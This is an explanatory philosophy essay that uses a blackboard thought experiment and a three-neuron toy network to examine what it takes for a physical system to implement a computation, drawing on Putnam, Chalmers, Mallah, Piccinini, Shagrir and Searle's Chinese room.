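# Does a blackboard updated by people implement the brain network it depicts?

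## The blackboard case and the questions it raises

The blackboard case is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. Researchers have a blackboard large enough to hold one mark for every neuron in a human brain. They write a 1 for each neuron that is firing and a 0 for each that is silent, and they keep updating the marks so that the board always matches what the brain does. Nobody could do this in practice, because a brain has tens of billions of neurons and changes within milliseconds. But if somebody could, would the board, or the board together with the people who update it, be running the brain's network? Or would it only describe the network, the way a weather map describes a storm? And if it did run the network, would there be a mind there?

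Most people immediately feel sure that chalk has no mind, but functionalism, a popular theory, makes this harder to defend than it looks. According to functionalism, a state is a pain or a belief because of its causal role in a system, whatever the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately crude example, in which pain is whatever state bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce worry, a wish for the state to end, and wincing. In humans, the firing of certain nerve fibres might play that role. In a Martian made of silicon, something else might play it, and the Martian would also be in pain. If a silicon system can be in pain, it is fair to ask whether a chalk one can.

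To answer, a functionalist has to know when a physical system really has a given organization. A system that runs an abstract network or program is usually said to implement it. A laptop playing chess implements a chess program, but a printout of the program does not, even though it contains every instruction. The blackboard is hard to classify because it resembles both. Its marks sit on a surface like print, but they change in step with a working brain.

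### A network of three neurons

A network small enough to follow by hand will do for most of what matters. Take three neurons, A, B and C, each either on (1) or off (0), which all change together at each step. Their transition rule, the rule that gives the network's next state from its present state and input, has three parts:

- next A = B and C (A comes on if B and C are both on now)
- next B = A or C (B comes on if at least one of A and C is on now)
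- next C = not A (C comes on if A is off now)

Each state lists A, B and C in that order, and the board starts at 010, with only B on. A stays off because C is off, B goes off because A and C are both off, and C comes on because A is off, so the next state is 001. The same rules then take the board through 011, 111 and 110 and back to 010, where the cycle repeats.

Early functionalists thought of the mind in this way, as a machine with a table of instructions, each of the form "if the machine is in this state and receives this input, it goes into that state and produces that output". The three-neuron network has no outside input, so its table needs only one line for each of its eight possible states.

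| Present state (ABC) | Next state | Does the run reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| 010 | 001 | yes |
| 001 | 011 | yes |
| 011 | 111 | yes |
| 111 | 110 | yes |
| 110 | 010 | yes |
| 000 | 001 | no |
| 100 | 010 | no |
| 101 | 010 | no |

A network that starts at 010 never reaches the last three lines, but they are still true of it. "If the network had been at 100, it would have gone to 010" is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had some state or input been different. Someone who only watched the run could not work out these three lines. Each of the three missing states could lead to any of eight successors, so 512 different rules (8 × 8 × 8) produce the same run from 010.

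### Four ways to work the board

The description "The researchers keep the marks matched to the brain" leaves out how they know what to write. The people who read, erase and rewrite the marks, called operators here, could be doing any of four different jobs.

In the copying version, the room contains a living brain or, in the small example, a scrap of tissue with three neurons. At each step, the operators measure its state and copy it onto the board.

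In the log version, the next state comes from a calculation done away from the board. An operator might remember the present state and the rule, work out the next state mentally, and write it on the board. A computer next door could do the same calculation. Either way, the board only records the results, and the calculation would go on without it.

In the replay version, the operators have a script prepared beforehand: 010, 001, 011 and so on. They copy out one line after another and need not know that there is a rule.

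In the rule-following version, the operators have only the rule. They read the present marks, apply the rule and write down the result, and they do not have to remember anything between steps. A new team could replace them at 011, because the state of the network is on the board. In the log version, a new team could not continue until somebody told them the state. If they got it by reading the board, they would have turned the log version into the rule-following version.

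A visitor at the back of the room would see the same marks in the same order in all four versions.

### The alteration test

We can tell the versions apart by interfering with the board. Suppose it shows 010, and somebody changes A's mark while the operators look away, so the board now shows 110. What do the operators write next?

In the rule-following version they write 010, because that is what the rule gives for 110. In the copying version they write 001, because the brain is still in state 010 and goes on to 001. In the log version they also write 001, because the calculation started from the 010 in the operator's head. In the replay version they write 001 because it is the next line of the script. In the last three versions, the marks on the board play no part in producing the next ones.

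| Version | Causal arrows | Next marks after the change to 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | brain now → brain next; brain → marks at each step | 001 |
| Log | calculation now → calculation next; calculation → marks at each step | 001 |
| Replay | each line of the script → the marks for that step | 001 |
| Rule-following | marks now → operators → marks next | 010 |

In the copying version, the brain causes every set of marks, and no set causes the next. This version is the most likely to mislead, because anyone who sees 010 can predict 001 and will be right every time. Similarly, low air pressure lowers a barometer's needle and then brings rain, but pushing the needle back up does not stop the rain. The log version has the same causal structure, with a calculation in place of the brain. In the replay version, even the lines of the script do not produce one another. If the script is a recording,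 their order comes from the brain that was recorded.

For the test to work, the operators must rewrite every mark at every step. If they changed only the marks that had to change, the false 1 at A would survive in the copying version, and the board would read 101 even though the rule had played no part. They must also accept the marks they find on the board. An operator in the rule-following version who remembers the 010 and corrects the 110 is using memory for part of what the board is supposed to do.

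A single alteration can also fail to show that a mark matters. Switching off B, instead of switching on A, changes 010 to 000. The rule takes both states to 001, so all four versions give the same answer. But B's mark does matter one step before the run reaches 111, when the board reads 011. Switching B off then makes the next marks in the rule-following version 011 instead of 111. A fair test therefore has to alter each mark in more than one state.

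Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, use a similar procedure. Their toy network has an input and two on/off variables, x and y. At each step, x takes the previous value of y, and y turns on if exactly one of the previous x and the input was on. If somebody forces x or y to a chosen value, a machine that stores both values in registers and updates them by this rule responds as the network would. Kanai and Ma contrast this machine with a "trace player", which stores the outputs of one run and shows them again in order. Its outputs match the network's on that run but go wrong when the input is different. The replay board works like a trace player. Kanai and Ma's definition of implementation requires the match to hold across a range of inputs and disturbances and "not merely along a single realized run". Whether implementation should require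 this is disputed, but the boards do differ in whether they meet the requirement.

### Pen, paper, sand and print

There are several similar cases, and it helps to ask which version of the board each one resembles. The best known uses pen and paper. Vasco, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, reposted one statement of it from Computational Functionalism Debate, a website that collects arguments for and against consciousness in digital computers. If running some algorithm makes a computer conscious, a person could carry out the same algorithm by multiplying the matrices on paper for as many years as it took. If only the algorithm matters, the written calculation should produce the same experience, though a thousand years of writing might produce one second of it. Vasco cannot see how any set of such operations could be conscious, so he rejects the theory that implies it. A commenter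 called Toby replied that the alternative is odder. Toby finds it harder to believe that you would never have existed as a conscious being if the only version of you had been a pen-and-paper simulation with all your thoughts and opinions. Both rely on a sense of what is too strange to be true, and it is not obvious why either sense should be reliable here.

Long calculations on paper normally resemble the rule-following board, because the person has to read earlier results off the page to continue. The person could also draw the symbols in sand and smooth them over as the work moved on, which is closer to the blackboard because the old states disappear.

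The closest published case is in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness* (Shiller, 2023), which imagines a firm that publishes a many-volume atlas of a single brain every year, recording the state of every neuron. To prepare each edition, the editors take the previous one from the library and work out what each neuron does next from the states of its neighbours. Over the decades, the editions follow the brain as it takes in perceptions and produces movements. The atlas works like the rule-following board, but more slowly. It passes the alteration test only for the library copy, because a change inked there alters the next edition, while a change to a customer's copy has no effect on it. Shiller notes that most of the copies are causally inert and that only some lineage of them has the brain's dynamics. Shiller also thinks it plausible that the atlas would not be conscious,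 so on this view passing the test is not enough for consciousness.

Salom (2020), in *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, goes much further, arguing that a brain working purely by classical physics has no greater power to produce experience than writing out a certain sequence of digits on any surface. Salom takes this as a reason to look beyond classical physics to explain consciousness. Such a sequence looks more like the log or replay board, since the digits already written need not influence the ones that follow. Salom challenges anyone who rejects the conclusion to name the step that fails. One candidate is the move from states that produce their successors to states that merely come before them.

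### Three questions to keep apart

People who disagree about the blackboard are often answering different questions. There are at least three:

1. Does anything here implement the network?
2. If something does, is it the board alone or the board with its operators?
3. Would implementing the network be enough for understanding or experience?

In the copying version, the brain in the room implements the network, but that doesn't mean the board does. In the log version, the best candidate is whatever does the calculating. In the replay version, nothing applies the rule while the marks go up, though something may have applied it when somebody made the script. In the rule-following version, no brain or calculation runs alongside the board, so if anything there implements the network, the marks have to be part of it. Even this conclusion depends on what implementation is. As Campero, Shiller and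 colleagues (2025) point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, philosophers still dispute what makes two physical processes carry out the same method. Hilary Putnam and John Searle thought that the answer depends on the observer, while David Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini look for it in causes, counterfactuals or mechanisms.

The choice between the board alone and the board with its operators arises because a person has to turn each set of marks into the next. The board would stay at 010 if no one updated it, and the operators need its marks to apply their rule. This differs from Ned Block's nation of China, where the citizens are themselves the parts of the network, each standing for one neuron and signalling to the others by radio. At the blackboard, the parts are chalk marks that the operators update.

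Even if we settled whether the board implements the network, we might still doubt that it has a mind. Understanding means grasping what something means, while having experience means there is something it is like to be the system. Searle used the Chinese room, in which a person follows rules for answering in Chinese without knowing the language, to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. Someone who accepts his argument could grant that the rule-following board implements the network perfectly and still deny that it understands anything. A functionalist could instead hold that the right implementation would be enough for a mind, but that no blackboard provides it. The three-neuron example doesn't help here, since nobody supposes that three neurons understand or feel anything, whatever they are made of.

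Functionalists can also disagree about the blackboard. In *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes the plain view that causal role determines a mental state from the stronger view that computational structure alone is enough for consciousness. Someone who holds the plain view can require a mental state to have real effects in the world. A state with no tendency to cause actual screaming, protest or avoidance would then not be pain, even if it followed the computational pattern exactly. A board that produces only more chalk marks would fail that requirement even if its operators made no mistakes, unless someone connected the marks for the motor neurons to a body that could move.

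## What it takes to implement a network

The simplest account of implementation is what the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls the simple mapping account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010), it has two conditions. The system's physical states must map to the network's states, and whenever the network goes from one state to another, the system must go from the matching physical state to the matching successor. The physical states can be made of anything, which suits a functionalist.

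All four versions of the blackboard pass the test because they show the right marks in the right order. The wall behind the board also passes, which is a problem for the test.

### Reading the network into a wall

The molecules in a wall keep moving, and the wall's exact physical condition never quite repeats. Suppose we record that condition at five moments, one second apart, and call the results w1 to w5. We pair w1 with 010, w2 with 001, w3 with 011, w4 with 111 and w5 with 110. Under this pairing, the wall goes through the states of the three-neuron network in the right order. To restart the cycle, we pair the next condition, w6, with 010 as well, so that "the wall is in state 010" means that it is in w1 or w6. A different pairing would match the same sequence of conditions to a different network, because this kind of matching requires only that the wall keep changing.

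Hilary Putnam turned this into a general argument in the appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). Chalmers (1996) quotes and criticizes the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Putnam assumes that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from some natural clock is always reaching it. He divides a seven-minute period into seven stages and picks a machine that alternates between two states, P and Q. Let p mean "the object is in stage 1, 3, 5 or 7", and let q mean "the object is in stage 2, 4 or 6". Over the seven minutes a rock goes p, q, p, q, p, q, p, just as the machine's table requires. The same method works for any machine that has finitely many states and takes no input, including the three-neuron network.

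Putnam admits that a machine's inputs and outputs are harder to match to physical states than its internal states are, since a rock, for example, has no keyboard to receive typed input. He therefore argues only that any object with a given pattern of inputs and outputs implements every machine with that pattern, whatever happens inside the object. Functionalism would then collapse into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of how one is disposed to behave.

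Searle makes a similar claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, with a less technical argument. The wall behind him, he writes, is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would run any program, including any program in the brain. Searle thinks this follows from defining a computer as anything to which we can assign 0s and 1s. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody proposes building one out of pigeons, but under this definition a computer could be made of pigeons or a wall.

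These arguments, called triviality arguments, conclude that on a loose account of implementation, almost any object implements almost any computation. If that account were right, there would be little point in asking about the blackboard, because the wall would already be running the brain's network. Shagrir (2022) points out in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that a rock would also already be running every algorithm for a given problem, slow or fast, so computer scientists would be wasting their time looking for faster ones.

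### Eight conditionals

Chalmers objects to how the simple mapping account treats transitions. That account requires only that 001 followed 010 on the occasions when 010 came up. Chalmers requires that if the system were in the state paired with 010, it would go into the state paired with 001, however it had got there. Another common reply is that a state like "w1 or w6" is artificial, but Chalmers does not rely on this because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule such states out.

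The wall fails this in two ways. First, even the states it did go through do not reliably lead to one another. If somebody had opened a window during the third second, the wall might never have gone from w3 to w4. Putnam argued that each stage does determine the next, but his argument uses information about what reaches the object from outside during the next stage. Chalmers replies that this is close to assuming the result, since we can work out the next state if we know everything that will act on the object in the meantime.

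The second failure is that Putnam matched his object to a trace, the record of a single run, which leaves out the states that never came up. The network's table has eight lines, so an implementation must satisfy eight conditionals. A run from 010 tests only five of them, and no condition of the wall corresponds to 000, 100 or 101.

In a larger network, a run tests a far smaller share of the conditionals. A network of 300 on/off neurons has 2<sup>300</sup> possible states, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, and a run of a million steps visits at most a million of them. So on Chalmers's account, whether something implements a brain's network depends almost entirely on what it would do in states it will never be in. Some philosophers, including Bishop in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, find this hard to accept.

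### A clock and a dial

Surprisingly, eight true conditionals are still not enough. Chalmers shows this himself, by repairing Putnam's argument. Take an object with two parts. One is a clock, which steps through new states whatever happens around it. The other is a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. We can then pair their combined positions with the states of the three-neuron network:

| Dial setting | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 | Clock at 5 | Clock at 6 |
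|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 010 | 001 | 011 | 111 | 110 | 010 |
| 2 | 000 | 001 | 011 | 111 | 110 | 010 |
| 3 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 011 | 111 | 110 |
| 4 | 101 | 010 | 001 | 011 | 111 | 110 |

All eight network states appear in the table. With each tick of the clock, the object moves one cell to the right, and the next cell always holds the state that the rule gives. If the object were in the position for 100, it would go to the position for 010, and it would do so reliably because the clock is reliable. If the rows extend for as long as the clock runs, every such conditional is true. But nothing in the object resembles three neurons affecting one another.

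This trick is harder when the machine takes inputs, but it still works. If the object keeps a record of every input, we can pair each possible record with the state the machine would reach after those inputs. Chalmers describes a device that outputs zero whatever we type in. If we add a dial and a record of the inputs, the device counts as implementing a program that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero regardless of the result.

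### Separate parts for separate neurons

Chalmers concludes that treating each state of the machine as a single item with no parts was a mistake. He replaces this approach with the combinatorial-state automaton, a formal machine whose total state is a list of its components' states. Its rule determines each component's next state from the current list and the input. The three-neuron network already has this form, since a state such as 010 is a list of three values and the network's rule has one line for each neuron.

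Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, gives conditions for implementing such a machine, which we can restate for a network:

1. The physical system divides into separate parts, one for each neuron. The natural way to ensure this is to give each neuron its own region of space.
2. Each part has physical states that we can pair with the values its neuron can take.
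3. For every possible combination of values and inputs, being in that combination reliably causes the system to enter the combination that the network's rule gives next.

The clock and dial fail the first condition because no part of the object is neuron A. The values of A, B and C all depend on the clock and dial together. On the blackboard, anybody can point to A's mark and change it without changing the marks for B and C.

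These conditions are demanding. The three-neuron network needs eight conditionals to hold, each specifying one of eight possible next states, so there are 8<sup>8</sup>, or 16,777,216, possible sets of conditionals. Chalmers calculates that a machine with a thousand components, each with ten possible values, needs at least 10<sup>1000</sup> conditionals to hold, each specifying one of 10<sup>1000</sup> results. He sees no reason to think a wall would satisfy them by chance.

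Having separate parts also lets us state finer conditionals. A's next value depends only on B and C, B's only on A and C, and C's only on A. That gives ten small conditionals: four for A, four for B and two for C. The run from 010 exhibits nine of them, all except "if B and C are both off, A goes off." But a system can exhibit a conditional without satisfying it. The copying board exhibits the same nine, although none of its marks affects any other.

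Chalmers leaves two problems open. One is that some bizarre systems still meet the conditions. An example is a system with three regions, each of which stores a complete record of what was in all three at the previous step. Each record therefore contains the system's whole past, so we can pair the records with the states of any three-part network. Such a system triples in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times larger, so nobody will ever build one that runs for long. Chalmers would still like to exclude it, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition.

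Requiring separate regions may also be too strict. Computers often move a piece of data around in memory and keep a pointer to where it is. A crew short of blackboard space might do the same, writing A's mark wherever there was room and keeping an index of locations. It would be odd if that alone stopped the board from implementing the network. Chalmers suggests that such a system implements a larger machine, which includes the index, and that this machine has a purely mathematical relation to the original one.

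### When the interpretation does the work

Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, thinks the first problem is more serious than Chalmers allows, because an ordinary weighing scale is enough to raise it. In a version of his example adapted to the three-neuron network, A has a 4-gram weight, B a 2-gram weight and C a 1-gram weight, and each weight is on the scale if its neuron is on. The pointer then shows a total from 0 to 7 grams, and each total corresponds to exactly one state of the network. A comes on next if B and C are both on, which happens at 3 grams and at 7. The pointer can therefore stand for A's next value, with 3 and 7 read as "on" and every other total as "off".

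The weights and the pointer are all in different places, and the pointer reliably moves to the right position for all eight combinations. The scale therefore seems to compute "B and C". But the scale only adds up weights, and the function it computes depends on how we interpret the pointer's position. If we had read other positions as "on", it would have computed some other function just as well.

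Mallah's remedy is to limit how much each part can reveal. His first rule is that if we know how the system works and examine the physical state that stands for A's present value, we must not learn more about the earlier values that produced it than A's value alone would tell us. The pointer breaks this rule. A reading of 2 grams shows that B was on and C was off, whereas "off" alone shows only that B and C were not both on. His second rule is that the physical state that stands for one component must not reveal the present values of the others. This excludes the clock and dial, whose positions reveal every component's value.

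The chalk marks satisfy both rules. A 1 at A shows that B and C were both on a moment ago, but this follows from the value alone. A 0 at A does not show which of them was off. A real chalk mark has other features that might hold clues to the past, such as its slant or a smudge left by the previous mark. Mallah allows for this by grouping physical states into ranges, so that every recognizable 1 counts as the same state.

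The board would break the first rule if the operators recorded the whole previous state as a digit from 0 to 7 in A's place and left visitors to read 3 and 7 as "on". The visitors would then be applying the rule for A, whereas on the rule-following board the operators apply it before they write the mark.

In another of Mallah's examples, a row of switches happens to show the right answer for its present input. Somebody claims that the switches compute the answer, because the output is right for this input and would be right for any other if Bob came by, worked it out and set the switches. But Bob is not coming. Mallah calls this a trivial computation, since we could say the same of any switches. Likewise, a crew working from a script could not strengthen its claim to implement the network by pointing out that a mathematician might have come by if the marks had been different. On the rule-following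 board, though, somebody does read the marks and work out the answer at every step.

### Accounts that add a function or a meaning

Even with these restrictions, everything implements something. A rock, for example, implements a machine with one state that it never leaves. Chalmers accepts this and thinks it is harmless as long as the rock does not also implement everything else. Others want an account on which rocks and stomachs do not compute at all.

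Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, starts from mechanisms whose parts have functions, as a computer's memory and processor do. A mechanism computes if its function is to process states according to a rule that depends only on differences between those states, not on what they are made of. In *The Mind as Neural Software?*, Piccinini says that a system's functional organization includes the components that bear its states and what those components do, as well as the order in which the states occur.

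The mechanistic account has the advantage of allowing for mistakes. Suppose an operator sees 110 and writes 011 instead of 010. On the mechanistic account, the mechanism has miscomputed, but on the causal account it is harder to say what went wrong, because what the board did fits a different rule. Mistakes matter for a board the size of a brain because, with tens of billions of marks, operators who got one mark in a million wrong would make tens of thousands of errors at every step. Chalmers requires the transitions to be reliable but does not specify how reliable.

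Piccinini has since worked with Neal Anderson on what they call a robust mapping account. They present it on a philosophy blog in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*. A commentary on the same blog, *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*, describes the account as a move away from the mechanistic framework.

On semantic accounts, a system computes only if its states represent something. Shagrir thinks Chalmers is largely right about implementation, but that a system can implement a formal structure without computing. His example is a spin glass, a magnetic material whose particles influence one another's alignment. Its particles can interact in the same abstract pattern as the units of an artificial neural network that solves a chess puzzle. Physicists describe both with the same kind of mathematics but say that only the neural network computes. Shagrir thinks this is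 because the network's states represent something, such as the positions of queens on a chessboard, and relations among those states mirror relations among the things they represent.

For Shagrir, representation supplements implementation and cannot replace it, so the copying board does not implement the network just because its marks accurately represent neurons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that few people would count painting a picture or recording a speech as a computation, although both produce representations. The copying board is also a recording, made while the brain is active.

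### How the four boards fare

| System | Simple mapping | Causal, with separate parts | Mechanistic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | Yes | No | No, it has no job of processing states | No |
| Copying board | Yes | No, the brain produces each set of marks | No, the marks display the brain's states | No, it represents the network without implementing it |
| Log board | Yes | No, though the separate calculation might | No, the marks record a calculation done elsewhere | No, for the same reason |
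| Replay board | Yes | No, the script produces each set of marks | No, the operators play back a sequence | No, it is a recording |
| Rule-following board | Yes | Yes, if a cause may pass through people | Yes for board and operators together, if processing the marks is their job | Yes, if it meets the causal condition and the marks represent something |

The copying board fails the causal condition in the same two ways as the wall. It fails for states that the brain never enters, since a board altered to 100 goes to whatever state the brain enters next. It also fails for the five states in the run. Suppose the brain is at 111 and somebody changes the board to 010. The rule gives 001, but the operators copy the brain's next state and write 110. So the board does not reliably follow "if 010, then 001", even though it has shown that transition many times. The log and replay boards fail in the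 same way.

These boards do implement a network, but one whose three parts never affect one another. If we treat whatever the operators copy as the board's input, each mark reliably takes the value of the input it receives. A row of three lamps, each with its own switch, implements the same network.

The operators of the rule-following board also act on it from outside, but what they do depends on the marks. If the board shows 110, an operator sees the marks, works out that the rule gives 010, and writes 010. The operator would apply the rule in the same way to any of the eight states. Chalmers requires the present state to cause the next one reliably, and his definition neither mentions nor rules out causes that run through a person. He accepts such causes and describes the person as a facilitator, but someone could accept his definition and still reject them.

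It also matters what we count as the system. If the system is the board alone, the conditionals hold only while the operators are at work. When they stop, the board stays at 010. Chalmers is undecided about how far to excuse failures that come from unusual surroundings. A desktop computer also stops when unplugged, and we don't usually conclude that it never implemented its program. But the computer depends on its power supply only for electricity, while the board depends on operators who know the rule.

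### What the operators' intentions can settle

If computing depends on function or meaning, the operators' intentions for the board carry some weight. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, argues that being a computer is partly a matter of how we look at a system, and that some computations work on meanings that people have assigned. The states of a chess program represent positions on a chessboard because we interpret them that way. The operators could similarly give their marks a meaning by agreeing that a 1 in the first position stands for neuron A firing.

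If people only copy the network's states onto a board, agreeing that the board implements the network does not make it do so. Even if they sincerely believe they are running the network, the marks on the board still have no effect on the marks that follow. On the mechanistic account, declaring that the board's function is to compute would at most give it a function it never performs.

The people following the rules also don't need to have the brain in mind. They might think they are solving a puzzle about 0s and 1s, and the present marks would still produce the next ones. On a semantic account, we would then have to ask whether the marks represent anything. The marks might get their meaning from whoever set up the project. Or they might need only a mathematical meaning, as the philosopher Frances Egan proposes for computational states in general, in which case 0 and 1 could stand for numbers.

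Searle would say that this doesn't resolve the main difficulty, which is that whether a thing computes always depends on an observer. He thinks that nothing is a 0 or a 1 until somebody treats it as one. He concedes that a tighter definition of computation, which includes causal relations among a program's states, could probably avoid the conclusion that every wall runs every program, but computation would still depend on an observer in his view. His Chinese room argument is a separate one about whether formal structure could ever be enough for meaning.

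The blackboard shows how much depends on the observer. Suppose a second group of visitors reads every 1 as "off" and every 0 as "on". They see the same chalk, but the rule they find in it is different:

- next A = B or C
- next B = A and C
- next C = not A

This is a different network, and the rule-following board implements it too. When the operators see 010 turn into 001, the visitors see 101 turn into 110, as their rule requires, and the board's changes match that rule from all eight states. Chalmers expects this, since he thinks one system can implement several computations at once and people may choose which to talk about. Shagrir sees such cases as a reason to bring in meaning, because something has to determine which of the two networks the board is computing. The operators' intentions could do that. On a copying board, there would be no implemented networks to choose between, because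 the marks do not produce one another under either reading.

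## Searle's position: formal structure is never enough

Even if the rule-following board implements the brain's network, John Searle would deny that it understands anything. In his view, a copy of a brain's formal structure (the pattern of its states and the rules that lead from one to the next) leaves out whatever in brains produces minds. The best-known argument for this is the Chinese room, which Searle presented in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980).

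### The Chinese room

Searle's first target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People who are asked whether he ate the hamburger can answer no without being told, because they know how restaurants work. Schank's program stored similar background information and could give the same answer. Some researchers concluded that a computer running such a program literally understood the story. Searle calls their view strong AI, the view that the right program, with the right inputs and outputs, is enough for a mind. He doesn't object to using programs as tools for studying the mind, which he calls weak AI.

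To test strong AI, Searle imagines doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese.

1. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing. They call it the script, but he doesn't know that.
2. They give him a second batch, which they call the story, and rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the script. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes.
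3. They give him a third batch, which they call the questions, with more rules about which shapes to hand back.
4. He follows the rules and hands back strings of symbols, which the people outside read as answers.

After a while, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions in English just as well, but he knows what those questions mean, while the Chinese ones are squiggles to him. He has everything that the program could give a computer. So if running it does not make him understand Chinese, Searle argues, running it does not make a computer understand Chinese either. Searle thinks the computer's understanding is zero, not partial like his own understanding of German.

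The man's job is much like that of the operators at the rule-following board, who also recognize marks by shape and could apply the rule for A without knowing that a 1 stands for a firing neuron. But the symbols in the room are words that a Chinese reader could understand, while nobody could read a thought from the neuron marks on the board.

### Which premise carries the weight

Searle (1984) states the premises of the argument in *Can Computers Think?* and says how he thinks we know each one. "Syntax" here refers to the formal shape and arrangement of symbols, and "semantics" refers to their meaning.

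- Computer programs have a purely formal, or syntactic, definition. (He takes this to be true by definition.)
- Minds have contents, so a thought can be about Kansas City or a cold beer. (He takes this to be an obvious fact.)
- Syntax is not sufficient for semantics. (He takes this to be a conceptual truth.)
- Therefore, no program is sufficient by itself to give a system a mind.

Searle's argument depends mainly on the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Churchland and Churchland, in *Could a Machine Think?*, say that this premise carries "90 percent of the weight" of a conclusion almost identical to it. They also think it begs the question. Classical AI research was a bet that the right activity among symbols, properly connected to inputs and outputs, would produce the same mental states that people have, and anyone who accepts Searle's premise is already assuming that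 the bet has failed.

Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, admits that he spent little time arguing for the premise, because he considers it a logical truth. He uses the Chinese room to make it vivid. He also supports it with a second example, in which the man in the room gets bored and decides to treat the symbols as chess moves, while a woman looking in through the window finds that she can read them as stock market predictions. Nothing about the symbols makes any of these readings the correct one. Similarly, all eight lines of the three-neuron table from earlier stay the same if A, B and C are lamps, or committee members who vote again each round.

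This is a good argument that rules about shapes don't pick out one meaning, but it doesn't follow that nothing else about a running system could. A list of a brain's firings is also just 0s and 1s, and could be read as a chess game even though the person may be thinking about lunch. Searle would agree, and say that the brain must get its meanings from something other than the pattern. Many of his critics say the same, but think the brain gets them from a causal connection to the world, which a machine could have too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* names several philosophers who have at some time favoured putting the program into a robot with cameras and arms. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of his symbols now come from a camera and others move the arms, but he doesn't know this and has only gained more symbols. If he is right,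 connecting the blackboard to a body would not help it to mean anything.

Chalmers makes a different objection with a parody, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia. It argues that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The argument fails because baking is a physical process, even though a recipe on a page can't crumble. Chalmers thinks Searle makes the same mistake about programs, which do nothing on a shelf but are sets of physical causes when they run.

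In his 1980 paper, Searle grants that symbols have one causal power when a program is running, which is to produce the next stage of the program. A computer's other effects, such as giving off heat, come from what it is made of, which believers in strong AI say doesn't matter. The marks have exactly this power on the rule-following board, but not on the copying, log or replay boards. So Searle and Chalmers could agree about everything the marks do on the rule-following board and still disagree about whether enough activity of that kind could be a mind.

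### A man working water pipes

One objection to the Chinese room closely resembles the blackboard case. Searle calls it the brain simulator reply and credits it to researchers at Berkeley and MIT. Suppose a program simulates the sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain as the speaker understands a story and answers questions about it, rather than using information about restaurants. Proponents argue that if the program matches the brain synapse by synapse, nothing needed for understanding could be missing.

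Searle remarks that this is an odd thing for a supporter of strong AI to say. The attraction of strong AI was that the mind is like a program and the brain is only the hardware, so nobody would have to study neurons to understand thinking. He then replaces the computer with a set of water pipes and valves, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols come in, a man looks up in an English rule book which valves to open and close. After the right "firings", the answer comes out at the far end. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thinks it obvious that the pipes don't either. He finds it absurd that the man and the pipes could understand it together.

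As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, Searle's pipes example rests on different evidence from the Chinese room, where he could report from the inside that he didn't understand. With the pipes, he relies on our feeling that plumbing can't understand anything. Gottfried Leibniz relied on a similar feeling three centuries ago, when he imagined walking into a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill and finding only parts that push one another. But a visitor to an enlarged brain wouldn't find any understanding there either.

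Searle also doesn't say how the man chooses the valves. If he checks which pipes are carrying water and sets the next valves accordingly, the pipes work like the rule-following board. If the rule book gives him a complete list of settings as soon as the question arrives, he is closer to an operator with a script, and he would open the same valves even if somebody had drained half the pipes. Searle doesn't think this difference matters, since he expects no understanding in either case, but it matters a great deal to a functionalist, because the pipes share the brain's causal structure only if their present state helps to determine their next one.

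The Stanford Encyclopedia describes another case in which the intuition is much weaker. A man, Otto, has a disease that disables his neurons one by one. Next to each disabled neuron, surgeons install an artificial one that Searle controls by radio, working valves and switches in his room whenever a light comes on. The artificial neurons affect their neighbours as the old ones did, so Otto's behaviour doesn't change. Does Otto notice anything, and if so, after how many neurons? As with the water pipes, a man who understands nothing is doing the work of neurons, but few people would be confident that Otto's understanding had disappeared.

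### A gym full of people

In the article that *Scientific American* published alongside Searle's in 1990, Churchland and Churchland agree with him that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but they attribute this to the kind of machine it is. A classical computer applies rules to symbols one step at a time, whereas a brain does a huge number of things at once. The retina, for example, sends the brain almost a million signals simultaneously. Artificial networks modelled on the brain don't fundamentally work by applying rules to symbols. They turn one pattern of activity into another through many weighted connections. The Churchlands therefore think that Searle's argument would not apply to such networks even if it were sound.

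Searle replies with the Chinese gym, a hall of people who speak only English and do the jobs of the nodes and synapses in such a network. The gym gives the right answers to Chinese questions, but nobody in it knows any Chinese. He adds that parallel computing can't make a difference in principle, because one person working step by step can do any computation that many people can do at once.

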